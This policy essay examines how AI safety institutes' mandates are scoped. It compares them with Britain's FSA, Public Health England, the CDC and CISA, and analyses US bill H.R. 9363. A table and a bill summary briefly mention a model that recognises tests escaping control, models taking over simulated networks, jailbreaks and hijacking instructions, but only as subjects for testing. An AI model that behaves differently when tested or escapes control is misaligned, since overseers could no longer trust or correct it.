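AI safety institutes already pay fixed salaries, so the model applies to them only by analogy. Their rewards are larger budgets, ministers' attention and news coverage, which often follow clear results. But how clear the results are does not depend only on whether the harm is catastrophic or everyday.

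| | Easier to score | Harder to score |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe risk** | Whether a model can take over a simulated network | Whether a model that recognises a test would escape control outside it |
| **Societal harm** | Whether a model favours younger job applicants | Whether a chatbot gradually isolates its users |

A supporter of a narrow mandate can use the model to argue that simple bias tests would draw effort away from loss of control, but a critic can use it just as well to argue that scores for hacking would draw effort away from slow social harms. Taken literally, the model implies that one team should cover hacking and simple bias tests while another covers the two harder subjects, loss of control and slow social harms. Neither side has proposed this.

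### When do several missions really conflict?

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) examined a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those balancing more programmes performed worse. The main reason seemed to be that an agency with more programmes was more likely to have to help people or companies under one programme while restraining the same ones under another. This is a correlation, so some of these agencies may have performed worse because their jobs were harder.

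America's Atomic Energy Commission had conflicting duties because it both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974. Testing for both weapons risks and bias does not create the same conflict, since in both cases the institute examines the developer's model sceptically. On this evidence, a duty to promote AI, which several governments have given their institutes, may be a greater risk to an AI safety institute than a longer list of harms.

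*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that one agency with competing missions can do better than two if its tasks need coordination. In the model, staff perform worse when they do not know which goal comes first, but coordination becomes more important in the cases where this confusion does the most damage. The agencies with the most obvious reason to split may therefore also lose the most by splitting.

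### The Financial Services Authority: customers and bank stability

The two main jobs of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) were prudential supervision (checking that banks and insurers could survive losses) and conduct supervision (checking that firms treated their customers fairly). In October 2008 Royal Bank of Scotland failed, and the government put £45.5 billion into it. In 2010 a new government decided to break up the FSA. In April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority took over prudential supervision of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over conduct supervision.

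The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) contains unusually direct evidence that the breadth of the regulator's mission affected what it paid attention to. Its reviewers counted how often bank stability came up at FSA board meetings between January 2006 and July 2007, just before the financial crisis.

| Board business | Items | Items about bank stability |
|---|---|---|
| **Major topics for discussion** | 61 | 1 |
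| **Chief executive's reports** | 110 | 1 |
| **Reports from the head of retail markets, who supervised the big banks** | 229 | 5 |

Two of the five items in the last row concerned rival bids by Barclays and RBS for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, but the reports covered how British and Dutch regulators would divide the work, not whether a takeover was too risky. Board members later said they had also informally discussed the dangers to banks.

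Conduct had become so prominent for good reason, because firms had sold unsuitable pensions and mortgages to many people and the FSA was still dealing with the consequences. Its Treating Customers Fairly initiative also set firms deadlines in March and December 2008, and checking their progress took up a lot of supervisors' time while the risks to banks were growing. In 2005 the FSA's chairman had assured Tony Blair that only six people supervised HSBC, and the team for RBS was about the same size.

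Parliament had given the FSA both jobs, so this was not mission creep, and other causes of the failure were probably more important. International rules let banks operate with far too little capital. Under the stricter rules that followed the crisis, a bank like RBS would have needed core capital of at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets to avoid limits on paying dividends. The FSA estimated that RBS had about 2% by the new definition at the end of 2007. The new rules would have prevented RBS's disastrous purchase of ABN AMRO. A specialist regulator applying the old rules would have had much less reason to object to the purchase.

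The FSA did do some prudential work. In 2006 and 2007 its specialist staff spent much of their time on Basel II, a new set of international capital rules. They checked the complex models banks used to calculate their own risks, but this did not make RBS significantly safer. Ministers also wanted "light touch" regulation, and most experts believed the financial system had become more stable. A regulator with only one mission could have shared that belief and made the same mistakes.

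In March 2009 the FSA published *The Turner Review*, an analysis of the financial crisis by its chairman, Adair Turner. It found no clear link between how countries organised regulation and how well they came through the crisis. Spain's central bank supervised banks, while Canada had a separate prudential regulator, and both countries had suffered less than Britain. American agencies inspected banks much more intensively than the FSA did, with more than 30 staff from one agency on site at a bank of Citibank's size, but had been no better at preventing failures.

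Officials became more critical of the FSA's breadth over time. Turner said in a farewell speech that the agency "was asked to do too much", as Sinclair reported in *Turner*. He told Maddox and Elwes, in *Adair Turner the interview*, that even before taking the job he had doubted that one regulator should oversee both large banks and 20,000 financial advisers, because the work required different skills. Brittain's *PRA* reports that Andrew Bailey also thought the FSA had failed to balance its roles, though he was hardly neutral, since he ran the new prudential regulator, one of the bodies that replaced it.

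Mark Hoban, the minister responsible, told Parliament in December 2011 that the FSA had been responsible for everything from the largest banks to some 25,000 small intermediaries (*Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, Mark Hoban MP*). He had political reasons to blame the old system, and he faulted the previous government for this broad remit and for its light-touch approach. But he also complained that it had divided responsibility for risks to the whole financial system among three institutions, so that in practice none of them took responsibility. His complaints are therefore an argument against splitting responsibilities as well as against combining them.

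The FSA had also carried out its mission poorly in at least one case. After the bank Northern Rock failed in 2007, an internal audit found that the FSA had not supervised it to an acceptable standard. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

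The FSA's broad mission therefore seems to have contributed to its failure without being the main cause. The split also had a drawback. *The Turner Review* had pointed out that reckless lending can harm both customers and the bank, and that a single supervisor is better placed to notice the connection. Britain now relies on two regulators sharing what they know. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that separating missions can cause such coordination problems.

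Consumer protection, however, gained its own regulator, with staff and legal powers. When ministers moved the UK institute's focus to security, no similar body took over its work on bias.

### Public Health England: obesity and epidemics

The British government created Public Health England in April 2013 by merging dozens of organisations, including a specialist agency for infections and other hazards. The new body had to prepare for epidemics and encourage people to eat better, drink less and stop smoking. In August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that a body devoted to external threats to health would replace it. That body, the UK Health Security Agency, was set up in April 2021 and took over the work on external threats that October. Most of the health promotion work moved to a new office inside the health department.

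Critics of Public Health England said it had spent too much time telling people how to live and too little preparing for a pandemic. It had been unable to test enough people in early 2020. But its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, said it ran specialist laboratories for dangerous diseases and had never had the job of mass testing. Richard Murray, who led the King's Fund, a health think tank, said the agency appeared to have been found guilty without a trial.

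In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans concentrated on influenza. It also criticised an outdated national strategy and a confusing division of responsibility among many bodies. These failures involved the whole government, including departments and committees that had nothing to do with health promotion. Giving one agency responsibility for both health promotion and epidemics may have taken some attention from epidemics, but the inquiry's main findings give little support to the idea that this caused the failure.

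The inquiry found that high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity had made Britain more vulnerable to the virus. Preventing these conditions and preparing for epidemics compete for money and staff, but they are also partly complements, in Biber's terms, because a healthier population makes an epidemic agency's job easier.

The change made health promotion somewhat less independent of ministers. In 2015 Public Health England had recommended a tax on sugary food and drink, although the government did not want one at the time. Ministers announced a levy on soft drinks the following year. Staff inside the department may find it harder to publish unwelcome advice.

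The reorganisation also disrupted the response to the epidemic, as people had to build a new agency at the same time. The new agency had a clearer purpose but was not better run at first. The public spending watchdog lacked enough evidence to give an opinion on its first accounts.

### The CDC: the subject Congress wanted left alone

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began by fighting malaria and gradually took on other causes of death, including injuries. By the early 1990s it was funding research on firearms, including a 1993 study which found that people with a gun at home were 2.7 times as likely to be killed there as similar people without one. The finding was a correlation, and gun-rights groups accused the agency of campaigning for gun control.

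In 1996 Congress barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". It also took $2.6 million from the agency's injury budget, the amount the CDC had spent on firearm research the year before. The Dickey Amendment, as the restriction is known, did not forbid research, but officials could not be sure which findings Congress would treat as advocacy. A mistake might endanger the rest of the budget, so the CDC largely avoided the subject.

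No failure of epidemic defence had prompted the cutback in the CDC's firearm research. Opponents argued that firearms were outside the agency's proper mission, but they objected at least as much to what the research might be used to support. Narrowing the agency's work did not noticeably improve the rest of it. After more than two decades with very little firearm research, the CDC sent out faulty COVID-19 tests in early 2020. But the firearms programme had been so small that ending it could never have freed up much money or attention.

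The loss to research was larger. David Stark and Nigam Shah estimated in *JAMA* in 2017 that gun violence research had received 1.6% of the federal funding expected from the number of deaths. Young researchers had little reason to specialise in a subject with so few grants. Jay Dickey, the amendment's sponsor, later regretted its effect and called for research to resume. Congress clarified in 2018 that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, and in December 2019 it provided $25 million, split equally between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health.

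This case most closely resembles the UK institute's exclusion of bias. In both, politicians named a subject they did not want the agency to pursue, and the practical effect was probably greater than the wording required. The British wording, for example, seems to allow an occasional study of bias. Ministers can reverse the exclusion with another announcement, but replacing specialists who have moved to other work would take longer.

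### CISA: from voting machines to rumours about them

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the clearest example of mission creep among the four. Congress created it in November 2018 to help protect federal networks and essential services from attack. The government had already designated election systems as critical infrastructure, so CISA also helped state and local officials secure voting machines and voter records.

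From there it moved gradually into countering misinformation. A false claim that machines were changing votes could damage confidence in an election as much as an attack could, so CISA published a web page correcting rumours. Its staff also passed on election officials' reports of suspected misinformation to social media companies, which decided whether to remove the posts. In 2021 its director, Jen Easterly, said that the most critical infrastructure was "our cognitive infrastructure", meaning people's ability to agree on facts. Each step followed reasonably from the last, but few people who supported a cybersecurity agency in 2018 would have expected it to work on misinformation.

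CISA faced a political backlash. President Trump dismissed its first director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs contradicted his claims of election fraud. In 2023, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused the agency of helping to censor Americans. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs in a related lawsuit had no standing, so it did not decide whether officials had broken the law. By then, CISA had stopped forwarding reports to social media companies.

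After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration placed on leave CISA staff who had worked on misinformation, ended much of the agency's support for elections, and proposed cutting its budget by $491 million so that it could return to its "core mission". By the end of the year, CISA had lost about a third of its staff.

The work on misinformation gave opponents a strong reason to attack CISA, but there is little evidence that it made the agency worse at cyber defence. The misinformation team was a small part of an agency with more than 3,000 employees. The cuts did not restore the original mission, because many of the people who left worked on ordinary cybersecurity. Local election officials also lost help with finding weaknesses in their systems and learning about threats, though this help did not involve judging political speech.

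CISA's experience supports the argument that one controversial subject can endanger an agency's other work. Avoiding such subjects protects an agency only partly, since the US institute became a target even though it had focused narrowly on testing. CISA might also have been in danger without its misinformation work, because Trump's quarrel with Krebs was about whether the 2020 election had been secure, a question central to CISA's job.

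### How far the comparison with AI institutes goes

These four agencies are famous because something went wrong. An agency that has done several jobs well for 30 years is unlikely to attract an inquiry, so a list of scandals will exaggerate the dangers of breadth. The inquiries are also biased towards blaming an agency's structure, because a minister can fix that more easily than a mistaken belief that most experts shared.

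The FSA supervised tens of thousands of firms, so its leaders had little time for any one bank. The director of an institute with 100 technical staff can know about every important project, which should make neglected work easier to notice. But a small institute also has less room to add subjects, as the earlier staffing example showed.

AI safety institutes are also new. The oldest is three years old, whereas the Forest Service had decades of tradition and a workforce that believed in producing timber. A government could still change an institute's culture fairly easily by hiring different people. If Wilson is right, this will become harder as the staff settle into their critical tasks, so the subjects an institute tests in its first years may influence its work long after ministers change its mandate.

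Most AI safety institutes cannot issue binding orders. When the FSA neglected a bank's capital, it failed to use powers that might have prevented harm. An institute that neglects a subject mainly deprives other people of information, and they may never notice. The collapse of RBS made the FSA's failure obvious, but no comparable event would reveal that a study of discrimination was missing. An institute's mistakes of scope could therefore go uncorrected for longer than a regulator's.

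The pace of change may be the largest difference. Almost three years passed between the decision to break up the FSA and the opening of its successors, and banks were still recognisably the same kind of business at the end. At the rate the UK institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete would double about seven times over the same length of time. An institute would have to keep replacing its tests even if it never changed its list of harms, and a subject dropped for two years might be almost unrecognisable when the institute returned to it.

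## How can a mandate be written so that its scope is clear and can change?

Any list of harms for an AI safety institute will go out of date, so a government needs a way to revise it. Parliament and the public also need to know when a minister drops a subject, and why. The legal form of the mandate partly determines whether it meets both needs.

### Announcements and laws

British ministers founded their institute with a policy paper, dropped bias from its remit in a press release, and explained the change ten days later in a letter and a written statement. They did not need Parliament's approval for the change, but Kyle promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to keep both Houses informed and to place a copy of the letter in their libraries.

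A mandate set by announcement can be changed quickly. Ministers could give the institute a criminal misuse team as soon as they wanted one, whereas a bill might have taken a year or more. But old announcements pile up because nobody has to withdraw them. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), still gave the government's broad definition of AI safety from the 2023 summit, although ministers had since put bias outside the institute's focus. To work out the institute's scope, a reader has to compare several documents and decide which still apply.

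Ministers can also move an institute by announcement, as they did in July 2026. The Institute for Government warned that such reorganisations take time and energy and cause a loss of focus. It noted that the science department had only just come through its own upheaval.

A law is harder to change quietly, but legislators can write the wrong scope into it. In 2023, for example, Congress could have passed a law limiting the US institute to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. The institute would then probably have had no authority to test the kind of open-weight models that later proved most helpful to fraudsters, and only Congress could have corrected the mistake.

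Congress has been slow to legislate on the institute. In September 2024 the House science committee approved a bill to give the institute a basis in law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed the bill, but it never passed. The stated purpose of that bill, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), included evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The bill that members introduced two years later omits those words from its stated purpose.

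### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

The newer bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would put the US institute into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026 with one Democrat and three other Republicans. He then offered a revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Its entry for the table of contents still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", apparently because the drafters overlooked the name change.

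Under the bill, the institute's purpose would be to measure risks related to AI systems, "including national security risks and economic security risks". American courts usually treat a list that follows "including" as a set of examples, so the institute could measure other risks too. The House Science Committee's summary of the bill left out "including" and described a body that evaluates national and economic security risks. The bill's legal scope is therefore wider than its supporters described.

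Many of the specific duties apply to "covered" AI systems. The bill leaves the definition of that term to the director, who would have 180 days to publish it and could update it later. The definition would have to identify the characteristics and capabilities of systems with national or economic security implications. This is a sensible way to decide which models are covered, because officials could respond to new models without a new law. But the director would have to write the definition with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of CISA, and would not have to involve any agency that protects workers or consumers.

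**Threats.** The bill names seven threats that the institute must help to guard against:

- malicious code hidden in a model's files
- tampering with a model
- leaks of data
- hidden instructions that hijack a model
- copying a model by questioning it
- jailbreaks
- attacks through suppliers

A separate clause on voluntary testing agreements with companies lists cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Neither list includes loss of control or any societal harm.

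The director would have to consult the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. A general phrase covers other relevant agencies and lets the director choose which to consult, so the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Labor Department could have a say only if the director invited them.

Under the catch-all duties, the director could assess "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and take any other action needed to carry out the institute's general activities. These clauses give the institute most of its flexibility over which harms to cover, but they also leave that decision almost entirely to one official, who would not have to explain it.

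The institute could not regulate, make rules or enforce them. It could publish its evaluations but would not have to. It would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

**Money, staff and expiry.** The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the institute's current budget. The Commerce Secretary could hire specialists outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, but could appoint no more than 15 people "under this subsection". The same subsection covers the institute's ordinary staff, so the limit could be read literally as capping the whole institute at 15 employees, though the drafters probably meant it to apply only to the specialists. The institute's legal basis would end five years after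 the bill became law.

### Could the institute study hiring discrimination?

A director could probably test lawfully whether a new frontier model ranks job applicants lower because of their age. A model capable of serious cyberattacks would almost certainly be a covered system, and the bill does not limit what an evaluation of a covered system may look for. For a model outside the definition, the director could use the power to assess "any relevant" system. The study would also fit the institute's general purpose, because discrimination is a risk related to AI.

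A lawyer for a reluctant administration could point out that courts often read general words in light of the specific ones around them, and that most of the bill's examples concern security. The director would also have to avoid unnecessary duplication of NIST's other work on AI, and existing law already directs NIST to support standards for testing AI for bias. These arguments seem weaker than the one from the plain meaning of "including", but they would give a director who did not want to do the study a respectable reason to refuse.

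Access would be a bigger obstacle. The voluntary agreements cover risks to national or economic security, so a developer could decline to supply an unreleased model for a study of hiring. If it did supply information, the EEOC could not use it against the company. The institute could avoid both problems by testing the model after release, as any customer could, because its results would not come from the developer.

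The bill would therefore let the director study hiring discrimination but would not require it. A later director could end the work without giving reasons.

### What the committee changed

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0. Its *Opening Statement* lists three additions, passed by voice vote, that cover standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously. The last is the closest the bill comes to addressing loss of control.

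Representative Valerie Foushee, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed an amendment to add assessments of child safety, then withdrew it. The director could presumably still carry out such assessments under the catch-all clauses, but the amendment would have named a societal harm in the law for the first time.

Obernolte also withdrew two amendments. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that he called the $20 million "insufficient" for the institute's many responsibilities and proposed $100 million, then accepted that nobody could yet know the right figure. He dropped his proposal to lift the hiring limit for a similar reason. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill. Either sum would only be permission to spend, since Congress provides the money through separate laws.

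In August, Modern Action, a bill-tracking website, still listed the committee's vote as the latest action, and there was no sign of a full House vote by early December. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte has included a version of it in his wider draft law on AI, so the institute's legal basis may return in that form.

### Four designs and their costs

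Even with a clearer law, a government would have to decide who studies the harms outside an institute's main work. The table compares who would test a frontier model for age bias under four designs.

| Design | Who would test for age bias? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow remit, with named bodies for the rest** | The equality regulator | Several bodies need technical staff |
| **Narrow core, with a protected societal-impacts team** | The protected team | Fewer people for severe risks |
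| **Broad body with separate units** | Its discrimination unit | A new law and a much larger budget |
| **Technical service for regulators** | The institute, when a regulator asks | Regulators' requests interrupt its own research |

The British government is closest to the narrow design. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan said the government had committed to helping regulators build their capabilities, while the AI Security Institute's role was to build the evidence base. This division of work lets the institute concentrate, but it works only if each regulator has enough power, skill and access. A well-written mandate would name the body responsible for each excluded harm, and that body would publicly confirm that it could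 do the job.

The protected-team option has no obvious advocate. The UK institute comes close in practice because its social scientists kept working after 2025, but ministers have not guaranteed them any staff or money. A stronger version might reserve ten of the institute's 100 technical staff for societal harms, with their own budget and the right to publish. If a simple subject needs five specialists, as in the earlier staffing example, the team could cover two, such as discrimination and emotional dependence. The institute would have ten fewer people to build its next cyber range. The protection would also have to be set in law, or at least require Parliament's consent to remove, because a minister could withdraw a promise made in a press release without asking Parliament.

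Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and complained that regulation was fragmented. It wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). Such a body could trace a case of age bias from the employer to the model's developer, which no British regulator can easily do now. If it had separate units for security and rights, each could hire its own specialists. But the units would have the same leaders, and the Financial Services Authority's board showed how easily leaders can neglect one part of a broad mission. Developers might also be less open with testers whose colleagues could fine them.

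A technical service is closest to the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 proposal that the UK institute should help regulators test products. Regulators would keep their legal responsibilities and call on the institute's testers. If ten regulators each requested two tests a year, and each test took three people two months, the work would occupy ten full-time staff, or about a tenth of the technical team. That is manageable, but somebody would have to decide whose request came first. Subjects with no regulator, such as total job losses, would go untested because no regulator would request the work.

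### The November proposals in Britain

On 17 November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri published a plan for the institute to help build a British AI testing industry. The plan would change who the institute works for more than which harms it covers. Inspect, the institute's free testing software, could become the industry's standard tool. The institute would also help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify companies that met them.

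Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggested research with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk science, on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents. Less emphasis on pre-release testing would free some of the staff. They did not want the institute to become a research funder, though the AI Security Institute already reports more than £15 million in grants.

The plan might help indirectly with societal harms, because private testers trained on the institute's tools could eventually audit hiring software. But officials who are expected to help the British AI testing industry grow may find it awkward to report that its tests are poor. The government has estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

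MPs published a different set of proposals the next day. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. Most concern powers over developers, such as a legal right to examine models, compulsory reporting of incidents and the ability to stop a release. But the first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The MPs argued that the government should make these decisions, with scientific advice, and answer to Parliament for them. The institute's history supports that argument, since its staff removed discrimination from their testing priorities in February 2024, a year before any minister publicly defended the choice.

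The government has not settled the matter. In September, Narayan (2026) told the chair of the same committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

### How to change the list in public

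One solution is to divide the mandate between a law and a public list of harms. The law could set the institute's purpose, its duty to publish and the procedure for changing its scope. The list would name the harms the institute covers, and a minister could amend it after explaining the change to Parliament. H.R. 9363 similarly lets officials update the definition of a covered AI system, but it has no such list for harms, so a reader would have to infer from the institute's work which harms it covers.

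The list would need a scheduled review. The American bill would require an annual report to Congress on the institute's goals, priorities and measures of success, and its expiry after five years would force a larger reassessment. But five years is longer than any AI safety institute has existed, and the institute could close simply because Congress was too busy to renew it in time. A review by outsiders every two years would be safer, as long as the institute kept operating when a review was late. The reviewers should examine excluded harms as well as covered ones.

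Published reasons would make those exclusions easier to check. A British entry for hiring discrimination might contain four lines:

- **Reason for exclusion:** testers can study it in released models without secret knowledge.
- **Responsible body:** the equality regulator.
- **What that body lacks:** a clear right to examine the developer's model.
- **Next review:** within two years, or sooner if the body's powers or budget change.

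The third line is the most useful, because a minister who had to write it would have to admit the gap or fix it.

Some changes are too urgent to wait for a review, so the mandate could also list events that oblige the minister to reconsider a harm and publish a decision within, say, 90 days. Recent events suggest several:

- **A responsible body stops acting.** The EEOC's decision in September 2025 to close complaints based only on disparate impact would have qualified.
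- **An investigation fails for lack of access.** A regulator might report that it could not finish a case without a test of the underlying model.
- **Recorded cases rise sharply.** The surge in AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 is an example.
- **Models gain a relevant ability.** The discovery that AI could persuade people better than elite debaters would have justified another look at political manipulation.

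None of these events should automatically add a harm to the mandate. If they did, the institute could acquire new duties every few months without the staff for them, and campaigners would have a strong incentive to produce alarming figures. The minister should be free to refuse, or to send the problem to another body that has the money to deal with it. The same rule should apply when ministers want to remove a harm, and they should have to publish their reasons before the specialists leave.

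An institute also needs people who are free to start on a new subject. If all 100 technical staff have commitments for the next two years, adding a harm to the list will make no difference until some of them finish. Keeping five posts unassigned would let the institute begin work on one fairly simple harm immediately.
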